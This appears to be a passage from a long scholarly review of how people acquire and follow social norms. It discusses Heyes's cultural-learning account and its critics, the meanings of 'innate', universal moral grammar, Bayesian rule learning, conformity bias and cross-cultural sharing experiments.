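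Westra and Andrews prefer to start from the community. They define a normative regularity as a pattern of conformity that members of a community maintain by making conformity more attractive or nonconformity less attractive. Researchers can describe such a pattern as a rule without supposing that anyone has the rule in mind. This view is close to Heyes's reply, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to start from individuals or communities.

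### Whether there are two systems

Germar and Mojzisch (2023), in *Broadening the Scope and Dropping Dead Weight*, advise Heyes to give up the division into two systems. According to Heyes, two of their worries are that such theories are hard to falsify and that they require an explanation of how a child gets from one system to the other. Heyes answers that researchers can test specific predictions of the division, such as when children will protest at a puppet's mistake. She welcomes the need to explain the transition, and complains that theories of inborn abilities often avoid explaining development.

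But she also concedes that she has no detailed account of how hearing people talk about norms produces a new way of thinking about them. This is a serious gap, because culture is supposed to build the gadget during this transition.

There is some evidence that the layers can develop separately. People give more in economic games after experiencing institutions that punish stinginess effectively, but they don't become more willing to punish stingy players themselves. Heyes concludes that they have learned to give because giving was rewarded, without coming to believe that it is right. But they might believe that giving is right and think that punishment is the institution's job.

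The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, agrees that culture shapes explicit thought about norms, but finds Heyes's account of the implicit layer too minimal. He thinks humans inherit an implicit skill specific to norms, which evolved as people passed on difficult crafts such as toolmaking.

### One algorithm in different brain areas

Psychologists often distinguish between an algorithm, the procedure a mind follows, and its implementation in the brain. Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, argue that a process can be general at one of these levels and specialised at the other. For example, a learner could use the same equation to learn what benefits herself and what benefits someone else, while partly different brain areas carry out the computation.

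In one experiment, macaques learned that one picture meant juice for themselves, another meant juice for a second monkey, and a third meant juice for neither. They came to prefer giving juice to the other monkey over giving it to no one. The experimenters then damaged the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The monkeys kept the preferences they had already learned. When given a new set of pictures, they could still learn which one brought juice for themselves, but none of them learned to favour the other monkey.

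Heyes accepts the point and clarifies that she meant only that the algorithms are general. Her view therefore allows for inherited brain areas that specialise in learning about others. That is still much less than a norm system, since no monkey in the experiment was obliged to share. Vogel and Lockwood say the monkeys could no longer learn "new norms", but "new preferences about others" would be more accurate.

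Their commentary also complicates one of Heyes's arguments. She cites weak general learning in psychopaths as a sign that norms depend on general learning. But when researchers varied social and non-social learning separately, psychopathic traits were associated with differences in social learning, not in how people tracked ordinary rewards.

### Many routes to the same norm

In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews argue for a third position, that no single system, inborn or learned, explains how people follow norms. People may learn a norm because someone states it, because they work out what others expect, or because they copy the majority. Inherited tendencies, such as concern for infants, support some norms, while other norms need only reinforcement learning. For instance, someone who stands still on an escalator where everybody else walks gets jostled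 and soon starts walking without thinking of any rule.

People's reasons for complying also vary. Skiers mostly stay on the marked runs, as the rules require, because the runs lead to the lifts and the car park. Some may not know there is a rule. People uphold norms in equally varied ways, including revenge, gossip and praise. In the Navajo peacemaking tradition, people teach offenders about the consequences of what they did and help them regain a respected place in the community.

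Kelly and Davis also think norm psychology has many parts, but they believe the parts work together and share a function. Westra and Andrews call this weak pluralism and instead defend strong pluralism, the view that the parts have no common function and little connection with one another. Unlike Heyes, who expects the same two layers to lie behind norms in general, they expect the mixture of processes to differ from one norm to the next, and between people who follow the same norm.

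Westra and Andrews accept that their definition of a normative regularity covers even swarms of Mormon crickets, which march in bands up to 10 kilometres long when they run short of protein and salt. Each cricket chases the one in front to eat it and flees the one behind, so a cricket that stops may get eaten. They also acknowledge that strong pluralism makes few general predictions.

*Human and nonhuman norms* makes the approach more precise by comparing norms on six dimensions: rule-following, understanding of behaviour, collective agency, motivation, teaching and punishment. Researchers could profile each norm on these dimensions and see whether the profiles fall into a few types. Westra and Andrews also suggest that a norm should be more robust if people have several motives for keeping it. That would be worth testing, but Heyes or Sripada and Stich could easily accept it too.

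## What "innate" and "learned" mean, and how to test for each

Everyone in the dispute over norm psychology thinks people are born with some of what they need to follow norms and learn the rest. But "innate" has several meanings, and a trait can be innate in one sense and not in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in 1991. He objected that researchers showed a trait was innate in one sense and then assumed it was innate in the others. For instance, someone who found a behaviour in newborns might conclude without further evidence that upbringing had no effect on it.

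### Meanings that come apart

Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 definitions of innateness and found that none fully matched people's everyday judgments about which traits are innate. Six meanings matter most for norms. All six have exceptions, most of them taken from that article.

| What "innate" might mean | A case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| Present at birth | Babies start learning in the womb, and much sexual behaviour that people call innate appears only in adulthood |
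| Universal in the species | Practically everyone believes that water can be liquid, but people learn this |
| Highly heritable | Having two legs has a heritability near zero |
| Shaped by natural selection | Ospreys evolved to catch fish but have to learn how |
| Canalised, meaning that it develops in much the same way despite differences in surroundings | Kim Sterelny argues that people's ability to classify plants and animals is canalised, yet they learn it from others |
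| Not acquired by a psychological process such as learning | A change of personality after a brain injury isn't learned, but nobody would call it innate |

The osprey is the most useful case for thinking about norms because it illustrates how natural selection can favour a useful result whether or not the animal has to learn it. Ospreys snatch fish from the water with their talons, and each bird needs long practice to do it well. Suppose an early osprey had a mutation that made it keen to learn this. It would eat better than its rivals and leave more young, and eventually all ospreys would have the mutation. Catching fish would then be a universal trait that natural selection had spread through genes, even though every osprey had learned it.

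Similarly, natural selection could have favoured people who followed norms even if every child has to learn to think about norms. The osprey's mutation might make it keen on fishing in particular, which would be closer to Heyes's "Big Special" mechanisms, or it might just make the bird more patient and better coordinated, like her "Small Ordinary" changes.

### What heritability does not show

Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people in a particular population. In its broad form, it is a ratio:

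heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Variance is a standard measure of how much people differ. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 9,900 have two legs and 100 have one. Of those 100, 99 lost a leg in an accident and one has a rare genetic condition. The variance in the number of legs is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Genetic differences contribute about 0.0001 of this, so the heritability is about 0.01. If the town then prevented all accidents, the genetic condition would be the only remaining source of variance, and heritability would rise to 1 even though people's legs would develop exactly as before.

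Heritability can also be high for a skill that everyone has to learn. If all the children in a country had equally good reading lessons, most of the remaining differences in how well they read might be genetic. Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical with non-identical twins. Such studies of mindreading and imitation can help explain why people differ in these abilities, but cannot show on their own how people come to have them. The same limit applies to norms, because if almost everyone can understand that an action is forbidden, the heritability of that understanding could be close to zero whether it is innate or learned.

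### Canalisation and learning

The biologist C. H. Waddington pictured a developing trait as a ball rolling down a valley. The deeper the valley, the harder it is for a disturbance to knock the ball onto another path. The philosopher André Ariew proposes that a trait is innate to the extent that its development is protected in this way, or "canalised", against changes in the environment. He ranks birdsong as most innate in species that sing their own song even if they grow up in silence, less innate in those that need to hear some song, of any species, and least innate in those that need a tutor of their own species.

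Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery object that traits can't be ranked on a single scale of canalisation. Male cowbirds depend less than song sparrows on hearing other males sing, but they are more sensitive than most sparrows to how females respond during courtship. Similarly, children's readiness to follow rules might develop equally well with strict and lenient parents but poorly without conversation. Anyone who calls norm psychology canalised therefore has to specify which differences in upbringing it withstands.

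The philosopher Richard Samuels starts from the contrast between innate and learned, and calls a mental trait innate if it develops normally and psychology cannot, even in principle, explain how people acquire it. The first condition excludes the effects of brain injuries. Sripada and Stich probably mean something close to this when they call the mechanism for acquiring norms innate, since they think children use it to learn but do not learn the mechanism itself.

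It is often unclear what counts as a psychological explanation. A bird that sings its own species' song after hearing any song hasn't copied what it heard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would say that the sound merely triggered the song and that triggering is not a psychological process, though many behavioural biologists would consider it one. Mameli and Bateson think the disagreement is unimportant because both sides agree about what the bird needs to hear.

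### The case for dropping the word

In 1953, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published an influential attack on the idea of innate behaviour, aimed at Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of behaviour. Ethologists would raise an animal alone and call a behaviour innate if it still appeared. Lehrman replied that such an experiment shows only that the animal did not need whatever the experimenters had withheld to develop the behaviour. Later research found that mallard ducklings can recognise an adult mallard's call after hatching, but do it better if they have heard their own calls while still in the egg. Keeping them away from adults does not remove that experience.

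Lehrman's successors, the developmental systems theorists, argue that genes and environment build every trait together, so calling a trait innate explains nothing about how it develops. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues, for example, that it makes no sense to ask how many centimetres of one person's height came from genes and how many from food, because neither produces any height alone.

Griffiths suspects that the word "innate" survives because people everywhere tend to think of each species as having an inner nature. He and his colleagues asked people without scientific training about birdsong. People were more inclined to call a song innate if upbringing didn't affect it, if all members of the species sang it, or if it served a purpose, and each feature had this effect independently. Joshua Knobe and Samuels later gave the questions to scientists, who answered in much the same way,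 although the sample was small. People answered more consistently when they could see how the cases differed, so the confusion may be avoidable. Griffiths would still rather drop the word and ask about each property separately.

In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the philosopher Mark Cain defends the concept of innateness because many influential scholars use it, and he finds it hard to believe that they are all confused. This is a weak argument. Between 1900 and 1920, authors in the United States and England published more than 600 articles and books on instincts, and little of that research has lasted.

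Khalidi (2015) gives a better reply in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, arguing that the properties people associate with innateness tend to occur together in mental abilities. Mameli and Bateson accept that this could be true and suggest testing it by counting how many of the properties each trait has. If most traits had either nearly all of them or hardly any, "innate" would be a useful label for the traits with nearly all. When they wrote, nobody had systematically collected the evidence. Until someone does, researchers on norms lose little by saying exactly which property they mean.

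### Where the information came from

In reply to Lehrman, Lorenz asked a different question, which was where the information that fits an animal to its way of life comes from. Someone who works with her hands gets calluses where tools rub her skin, but ostriches are born with calluses where their legs will press on the ground. Both kinds of callus fit the animal's way of life, but the ostrich's form before any rubbing could cause them. Lorenz concluded that the information about where ostriches need calluses must have come from natural selection, through their genes.

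*New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) develops this idea. Female purple-throated carib hummingbirds grow long, curved bills that fit the flowers of one plant, and males grow shorter bills that fit another. A young bird's bill takes shape without any contact with the flowers. Its development depends on food, warmth and much else in its surroundings, as developmental systems theorists would insist, but none of these indicates the shape of a flower. The bill fits because birds with better-fitting bills left more offspring in the past, so the genes that helped produce those bills became common.

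This also explains why the properties often occur together in other animals. An animal with little or no culture gets information about its surroundings mainly from its genes and its own experience. A trait that fits those surroundings because of genetic information will usually be unlearned, reliable and typical of the species.

Humans also have culture, which makes these inferences much less safe. Suppose a way of preparing food improves health so gradually and irregularly that nobody notices. Families that happen to use it have more surviving children, who copy their parents, and the method spreads. A child who copies it has learned it, but she could never have discovered from her own experience that it was healthy. That information came from selection among families, although no gene carries it. An observer who considered only genes and individual experience would wrongly conclude that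 the method was genetic.

Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) explain in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* that Heyes builds on a similar idea of information in her book on cognitive gadgets. She applies it to ways of thinking as well as to practices such as preparing food.

### Poverty and wealth of the stimulus

Heyes proposes testing claims about the origins of norm psychology by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough usable information to explain what the child comes to know or do. Too little information, called a poor stimulus, is evidence for nature, meaning genetic inheritance. If there is enough, the stimulus is rich, and the child may have learned through nurture or culture. Heyes uses "nurture" for what children find out through their own efforts and "culture" for what they get from other people's knowledge. A child who tries to push into a queue and gets pushed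 back learns through nurture. A child whose aunt tells her never to drink from the well after a flood learns through culture, because she benefits from what others learned from illnesses before she was born.

To make a good poverty argument, researchers have to know how many examples a child has seen, what she has already learned, and what a general-purpose learner could do with that knowledge. Suppose a girl starts with 1,000 equally likely ideas about the rule at the ice-cream van, and each queue she sees rules out half of those that remain. She will need about ten queues to find the right one, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If she reliably gets it right after four, when about 62 ideas should be left, something else must have narrowed her choice. That could be an inherited bias towards certain kinds of rule, a general preference for simple explanations, or something she had already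 learned at the swings.

Training studies, in which researchers give some children extra experience, can help separate the three sources. Most of the methods Heyes has in mind instead compare people or animals whose opportunities to learn already differ, and she lists four such comparisons. Neither side has published a full set of predictions for them, but their theories suggest the following.

| Comparison | If humans inherit a norm system | If children learn to think about norms from others |
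|---|---|---|
| Ages | The ability appears before children have had enough experience to learn it | The ability appears only after the relevant experience |
| Individuals or groups within a society | Children develop it similarly even if they hear very different amounts of talk about rules | Children who have more or better conversations about rules develop it sooner or further, even if their genes are similar |
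| Societies | The rules differ, but people process them in the same basic way | Ways of thinking about rules also differ, depending on how adults talk and teach |
| Species | Other animals lack the specialised processes, even with similar social rewards | Other animals can learn to comply and enforce through the same general processes, but without language they do not develop explicit thought about rules |

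The age at which an ability appears does not establish whether it is learned, because children can learn early and some unlearned changes, such as puberty, come late. Heyes thinks norm researchers have made too little use of comparisons within societies and between species.

Comparisons between societies are easy to misread because a universal trait can be learned, like cooking or the belief that water can be liquid, and a variable trait can depend on a mechanism that everyone inherits. For example, the water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators while developing. Fleas with the same inherited mechanism may therefore look quite different if only one of their ponds contains predators.

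Both possibilities come up in the dispute about norms. The anthropologist Mark Stanford (2019) reviews books by Heyes and Robert Boyd in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*. He notes that Heyes wants to explain mental abilities that she thinks became universal through culture. Boyd, by contrast, thinks a genetically evolved norm psychology can stabilise almost any norm, which helps explain why norms vary so much. Differences between societies in how people think about rules would therefore be more informative than differences in the rules themselves.

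Researchers can also combine the comparisons. In her reply to commentators, Heyes credits one of them, Taumoepeau, with showing how. For instance, researchers might ask whether children in different societies start to follow, enforce and discuss rules in the same order. An order that depended on what adults in each society emphasised would support the learning account.

Heyes also considers an addition to the scheme, prompted by a comment from Sterelny. If natural selection were much better than cultural selection at producing useful ways of thinking, the usefulness of a norm-specific process would be some evidence that it was genetic. She doubts that anyone can show natural selection has this advantage.

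### Testing theories against each other

Even a good comparison may not favor one theory over another if researchers test only one. Heyes criticizes research on shared intentionality, the inherited capacity for shared activities that Schmidt and colleagues propose, for this reason. Researchers predict that children will do something in one condition but not in another, and they count the difference as support when they find it, even though a rival theory might have predicted it too. Heyes recommends contrastive testing, which means choosing conditions in which two named theories predict different results.

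Suppose children watch a group in which most people leave their shoes to the left of the door. Adults frown at them and smile at the few who leave their shoes on the right. If children object only to what is unfamiliar, they should object to a newcomer who leaves shoes on the right. They should object to one who leaves shoes on the left if they have an inherited system that detects norms from approval and disapproval. Objections to shoes on the left would count against familiarity alone as an explanation of early enforcement, but not against reinforcement learning, because frowns and smiles could teach children to dislike shoes on the left without any system specific to norms.

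## How children work out which rules hold

A child hears about a few violations of a rule and has to judge many cases that nobody has mentioned. If she is scolded for snatching another child's biscuit, the rule might be about snatching, about biscuits or about leaving other children with nothing. Defenders of an inborn moral grammar, unlike Sripada and Stich, tried to show that such evidence is too thin to explain what children come to know.

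### Universal moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail is the best-known defender of universal moral grammar, the theory that humans are born with principles for sorting actions into permissible and forbidden ones. He modelled it on Noam Chomsky's theory that an inherited grammar guides how children learn a language.

The main evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one story, a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Lopez (2018) explains in *Learning Moral Rules* that most people would allow the bystander to pull the switch but not to push the man, although one person dies and five live in both stories. Their judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means to a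 good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The man's body stops the trolley, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five.

*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reported three experiments with 125 adults. Men and women largely agreed about which actions were permissible, but they gave widely different reasons and consistently failed to state the principles that fitted their judgments. Mikhail and his colleagues inferred that adults do not teach these principles explicitly, and proposed that the principles develop from an innate faculty.

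This inference has a gap, because a mother who can't state a principle can still reveal it by scolding one thing more harshly than another. Mikhail's fuller argument is that anyone who judges by double effect must track ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and that children are unlikely to learn to track such abstract properties.

Preschoolers do make some distinctions of this kind. *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* reports experiments with 207 preschoolers. A large majority of those aged three to five approved of hurting one person to save five, but most did so only if the rescuer did not have to touch the victim. Touching is a much simpler cue than being a means to an end, however, so this is weak evidence that they grasp double effect. In *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues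 (2019) gave five trolley stories to children aged three to six and to their mothers, and found that mothers' and children's answers were correlated in all five. Principles that everybody shares can't explain why answers differ between families. Mothers may have influenced their children, or the families may differ genetically.

### Whether the distinctions are moral at all

Children might not need moral principles about acts and side effects if they already think about causes and intentions in a way that produces the same judgments. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, tested this with pairs of stories. In one pair, Ed is rushing five dying people to hospital when a cord trailing from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. Jack is also rushing five dying people to hospital, and he could save a falling climber by slowing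 down so that the climber can grab the cord, but he drives on.

People might call Ed more of a cause than Jack only because they blame him more. In an earlier study by Mark Alicke, people considered a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. Cushman and Young therefore wrote versions in which the driver is late for the theatre and what falls is a rock. Nobody does wrong by letting a rock fall, so blame can't explain any difference.

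The distinctions also affected people's judgments about cause and intention in these harmless cases. In the moral cases, people judged acts more harshly than omissions mainly because they saw acts as more of a cause of the harm. They judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect because they saw it as more intended. If this explanation is right, a child who learns that it is bad to cause harm on purpose will treat acts and omissions differently without having learned or inherited a rule about omissions.

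But morality may also affect the concept of intention. Leslie, Knobe and Cohen, in *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect*, told preschoolers about people who foresaw a side effect of their action but disavowed it. The children said the person had caused the side effect "on purpose" if it was bad, but not if it was good. So by about age four, moral judgments and judgments of intention influence each other, and the rocks show only that one direction of influence does not depend on the other.

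### The size principle

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, answer the poverty argument differently, arguing that a few examples contain more information than they seem to because a learner can also use what is missing from them. Lopez, a co-author, illustrates this with an experiment on words. Three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general, while those who heard it for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. Both meanings fit the examples, but three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

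Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise. If each example is a random draw from everything a rule forbids, then:

probability of the examples, given the rule = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ

Suppose a narrow rule forbids four ways of taking someone's biscuit, and a broad rule forbids those four and also four ways of letting someone go without. A girl hears about three violations, all of them cases of taking. If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the probability of these three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad one. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, although nobody has told her that failing to share is allowed. This preference for the smallest rule that fits, meaning the one that covers the fewest kinds of act, is called the size principle.

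This result assumes that she started out thinking the two rules equally likely, and that the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids. If she had thought the broad rule eight times as likely, the three violations would only have brought her to even odds. And if her father scolds her for whatever she happens to do, and she grabs a lot of biscuits, she learns almost nothing about omissions from his scoldings. Real scoldings probably fall somewhere between this case and a random sample.

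The size principle could also lead children to something like the doctrine of double effect. May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that she will cry. If all the violations a child hears about are like the first, the size principle favours the narrower rule, which prohibits only intended harm.

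But May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The size principle allows for this if children hear about such cases. It predicts that the rules children apply to omissions should be the ones adults illustrate with omissions. To test this prediction for each rule, researchers would need recordings of family life.

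### Teaching people invented rules

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments by Nichols and his colleagues in which people learned an unfamiliar rule from examples where someone's action caused a certain outcome. People then applied the rule to new actions that caused the outcome, but not to failures to prevent it. They counted such failures as violations only when the examples included them.

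Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people inferred that a rule concerned acts after a single example of an intentional violation. The size principle alone has trouble explaining this, because one violation in the biscuit example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People must have expected the rule to be about acts before they saw any evidence, and a nativist could say they were born with that expectation.

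Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people form an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like, from the rules they have already learned. In their experiments, people who first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely than people who learned three rules against producing one to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. Learning three rules had more effect than learning one. In a third experiment, people who read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

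These experiments show that people's expectations about rules change quickly in response to evidence, but not where those expectations came from, since evidence could change an inborn expectation too. Testing children who have learned few rules would be more informative, especially if some came from homes where adults often scold children for not doing things they should.

In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols extends the approach to the assumption that people may do whatever no rule forbids. Mikhail also relies on this assumption. Nichols argues that people could learn it from the way others teach. A child who trusts her parents to mention the rules she needs can conclude that an act they never mention is allowed.

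### What the learner must already have

The size principle helps a child choose between possible rules, but she must already be able to think of them. To consider a rule against intentionally causing harm, she needs the concepts of agent, intention and cause. Heyes notes that Nichols's model assumes these concepts are part of a rich genetic inheritance. A nativist can therefore accept all the statistics and still say that the important part, the set of rules a child can consider, is inborn. Nativists can also object that the experiments teach simple prohibitions, whereas children grow up to understand self-defence, recklessness and the duty to rescue. And even if an experiment shows how general learning could produce a rule, children may learn it another way.

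The first objection is a good one, but it supports universal moral grammar less than it seems to. Children also need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand a game of skittles. If those concepts are inborn, humans inherit a lot, but this doesn't show that they inherit anything specific to norms.

Nichols also disagrees with Heyes about how the learning begins. Heyes thinks it begins with rewards and punishments, as when hugs teach a toddler to hand over a toy car. Nichols thinks adults mostly just tell children the rules, and that only "a sadistic parent" would rely on reinforcement instead. May reasonably suggests that both matter. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn about white lies by noticing which lies get people into trouble. But a learner who compares possible rules is already doing something close to Heyes's explicit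 layer, and Nichols does not explain how a toddler who has only habits starts comparing rules.

People use more than examples to judge new cases. *Learning social rules* points out that they can ask what a rule is for and then change it to serve that purpose better, as lawmakers do when they close a loophole. In five studies in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, adults and children sometimes judged an action by what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. A child who reasons this way can condemn something she has never seen anyone punished for.

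### Whom a rule applies to

A rule can be limited to certain people as well as to certain acts. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. According to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Chudek and Henrich propose that humans evolved to prefer learning from and dealing with people who share their group's markers. If they are right, children might automatically assume that a group's rules apply only within the group.

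Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether statistics could explain such narrow rules instead. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. They then played a video that showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." If the rule applied to everyone, four in a row from the same group would be a suspicious coincidence when that group was small, but not when it was large. They repeated two of the conditions with 120 children aged five to eight. The table shows how often people applied the rule to the other group, next to the prediction for a learner who starts with no preference between a narrow and a broad rule.

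| Share of islanders in the group that broke the rule | Predicted | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds became more willing to extend the rule as the group got larger, as the size principle predicts. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the group's size, although their own statements of the rule showed some sensitivity to size. If they had automatically assumed that rules stop at the group's boundary, they would have applied the rule too narrowly instead.

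But the figures don't fit the unbiased learner well. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out favouring rules that apply to everyone. If the adults' answers reflect their degrees of belief, the 28 percent in the first row requires starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the broad rule, while the 48 percent in the last row requires only about 2 to 1. No single starting preference fits both. Adults respond to the statistics in the right direction, but much more weakly than an ideal learner would.

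The children's ages are also puzzling if one general process handles both rules and preferences. Children clearly use this kind of evidence to work out rules only at about seven, but three- and four-year-olds can use it to work out what someone likes. If a person keeps taking blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles, they conclude that she prefers blue flowers. Partington and colleagues point out that children readily extend norms and the names of things from one person to others, but treat preferences as personal. Young children may therefore expect people to share norms, and expect it too strongly for four examples to change their minds. That expectation might be inborn or learned, but it distinguishes norms from preferences.

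### From common to right

In the island experiment, someone announced that the ribbons were against the rule, but children often infer a rule when nobody has stated one. The psychologist Steven Roberts and his colleagues told children that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the younger ones were especially likely to say so. Heyes describes a similar result, in which children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of someone who listened to different music from the rest of the group and explained that "that's not allowed".

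Adults also infer what is right from what is common. In a survey covering 30 European countries, people who thought a questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was common tended to think it more justifiable. This is only a correlation, and people who dodge taxes may want to believe that doing so is both common and justifiable.

An experiment by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe is more convincing. They taught adults about an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", by showing them examples of different lengths and saying how good each one was for hunting. The adults' idea of a normal stagnar depended both on which lengths they had seen most often and on which were best. Bear and Knobe think people have a single representation of what is normal, which blends the average with the ideal.

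Learning that a behaviour is common does not always change what children think people should do. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, studied 234 American children aged six to nine. Hearing that a behaviour was common affected the children's beliefs about what people should do more than hearing that it was uncommon, except when the behaviour was a matter of personal preference. But children who were asked for their own views before and after hearing this information did not consistently change their minds, so commonness may matter most when a child has no opinion yet.

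Heyes thinks the slide from what is common to what is required is a problem for the acquisition mechanism that Sripada and Stich proposed. A mechanism that evolved to detect obligations should respond to signs of obligation, such as approval and anger. How common a behavior is might mislead a toddler or a hurried adult, but it should not affect people's considered judgments throughout life. Children and adults also disapprove of animals that are unusual for their species, even though no norm forbids being unusual. That looks more like a general dislike of the atypical than an error by a norm detector.

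A nativist could reply that following a custom in the mistaken belief that it is a duty usually does little harm, whereas ignoring a duty because it looks like a mere custom may bring a beating. Heyes calls this reply a fudge unless its defenders can specify the ancestral conditions in which making the first mistake was an advantage and show that people make it in matching conditions today. Her demand is fair, but this mistake is much less of a problem for Chudek and Henrich, who think that selection favoured noticing and following the majority's behaviour even before groups began to enforce their customs. If norm psychology evolved out of copying the majority, as they propose, it could be expected to confuse what is common with what is obligatory.

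Children minded an unusual taste in food less than an unusual way of greeting people, which suggests that they don't simply dislike whatever is unusual. By six, they seem to know which kinds of behaviour are matters of personal preference. They could have learned this from adults, who correct greetings more often than tastes.

### Copying the majority and the prestigious

Evolutionary theorists think two biases help people choose among the behaviours they see. Conformity bias is a tendency to adopt what most of the group does. In the strict sense, it means copying the majority more than in proportion to its size. If 60 percent of villagers plant early, a newcomer who copies one villager at random has a 60 percent chance of planting early, while a newcomer with conformity bias has a higher chance. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy successful or high-ranking people. Sripada and Stich suggested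 that innate biases of this kind, specific to learning from other people, could influence which norms children acquire.

Heyes argues that research since then has not found biases that are both innate and specific to social learning. Chimpanzees and young children tend to copy high-status individuals, or those whom others watch. But such individuals are often bigger and louder, and a child who follows other people's gaze will end up looking at them. Up to about age five, prestige bias could be a by-product of attention, which works the same way for objects. At least some prestige bias in adults seems specific to social learning, but Heyes thinks it comes from conscious rules about whom to trust, which people learn from their culture. For example, an apprentice might learn from other apprentices to watch the carpenter whose roofs don't leak.

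Researchers could test the attention account by making a low-ranking person more conspicuous than a high-ranking one. If children then copied the low-ranking person, attention would be enough to explain prestige bias at that age. If they still copied the high-ranking one, they would have to be responding to rank itself.

People might also choose whom to copy by inference. *A rational framework for group-based selective social learning* (2025) models a learner who tries to work out whose preferences match her own, partly from features that people share, because copying someone with different goals can be a mistake. A girl who likes climbing might copy the other climbers at the playground, even if more children are playing in the sandpit. If she followed an inborn rule to copy the majority, she would join the children in the sandpit instead.

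Conformity could also arise from reinforcement learning. In several studies that Heyes cites, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. If agreement works as a reward, people will move towards the majority view without any special rule for copying it. The scans can't show whether this reward response is inborn, and the same is true of the reward people get from cooperating and punishing.

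Even if conformity bias were inborn, it would not be the mechanism dedicated to norms that Sripada and Stich had in mind. Dual-inheritance theorists think it affects everything people learn from one another, including how to make an arrow or cook a root, and the bias can be useful for learning those things even if nobody is obliged to do them.

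## How children's fairness comes to match local norms

A child who has learned a rule may still break it, especially when following it means giving up sweets. Psychologists have studied this by offering children in different societies small rewards and a chance to share them. Young children mostly favor themselves wherever they live. In middle childhood, which starts between the ages of six and eight, they begin to behave more like the adults around them, whose behavior differs greatly from one society to another. Some researchers take this shared timing as a sign that all humans develop the same norm psychology.

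### Sharing in eight societies

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults from eight groups. Four groups lived in the cities of Berlin, Phoenix, Pune in India and La Plata in Argentina. The others were the Wichí of Argentina, who are settled former hunter-gatherers; the Shuar of Ecuador and the islanders of Tanna in Vanuatu, who farm and hunt; and the Hadza of Tanzania, who forage.

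Everyone played a Dictator Game with two paper trays. One tray held two rewards for the player and none for an absent, anonymous person of similar age. The other held one for each of them, so sharing meant giving up one reward. Before choosing, the player watched a video of a local adult talking about the trays. In the generous version, the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong. In the selfish version, the adult said the reverse, and in the neutral version, the adult said both choices were "ok". The adult never chose a tray, so the player could not imitate a choice.

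All the adult players saw the neutral video. About 54 percent of those in Phoenix shared, compared with 20 percent of the Shuar and the Hadza. Adults in every society except the Hadza then watched the other two videos and said which was more correct. Those who favoured the generous video were more likely to have shared. Whatever their own opinion, adults were also more likely to have shared if more people in their society favoured that video. House and colleagues take this as evidence that social norms influence sharing, but it is thin because it rests on a comparison of only seven societies (the coefficient was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.93).

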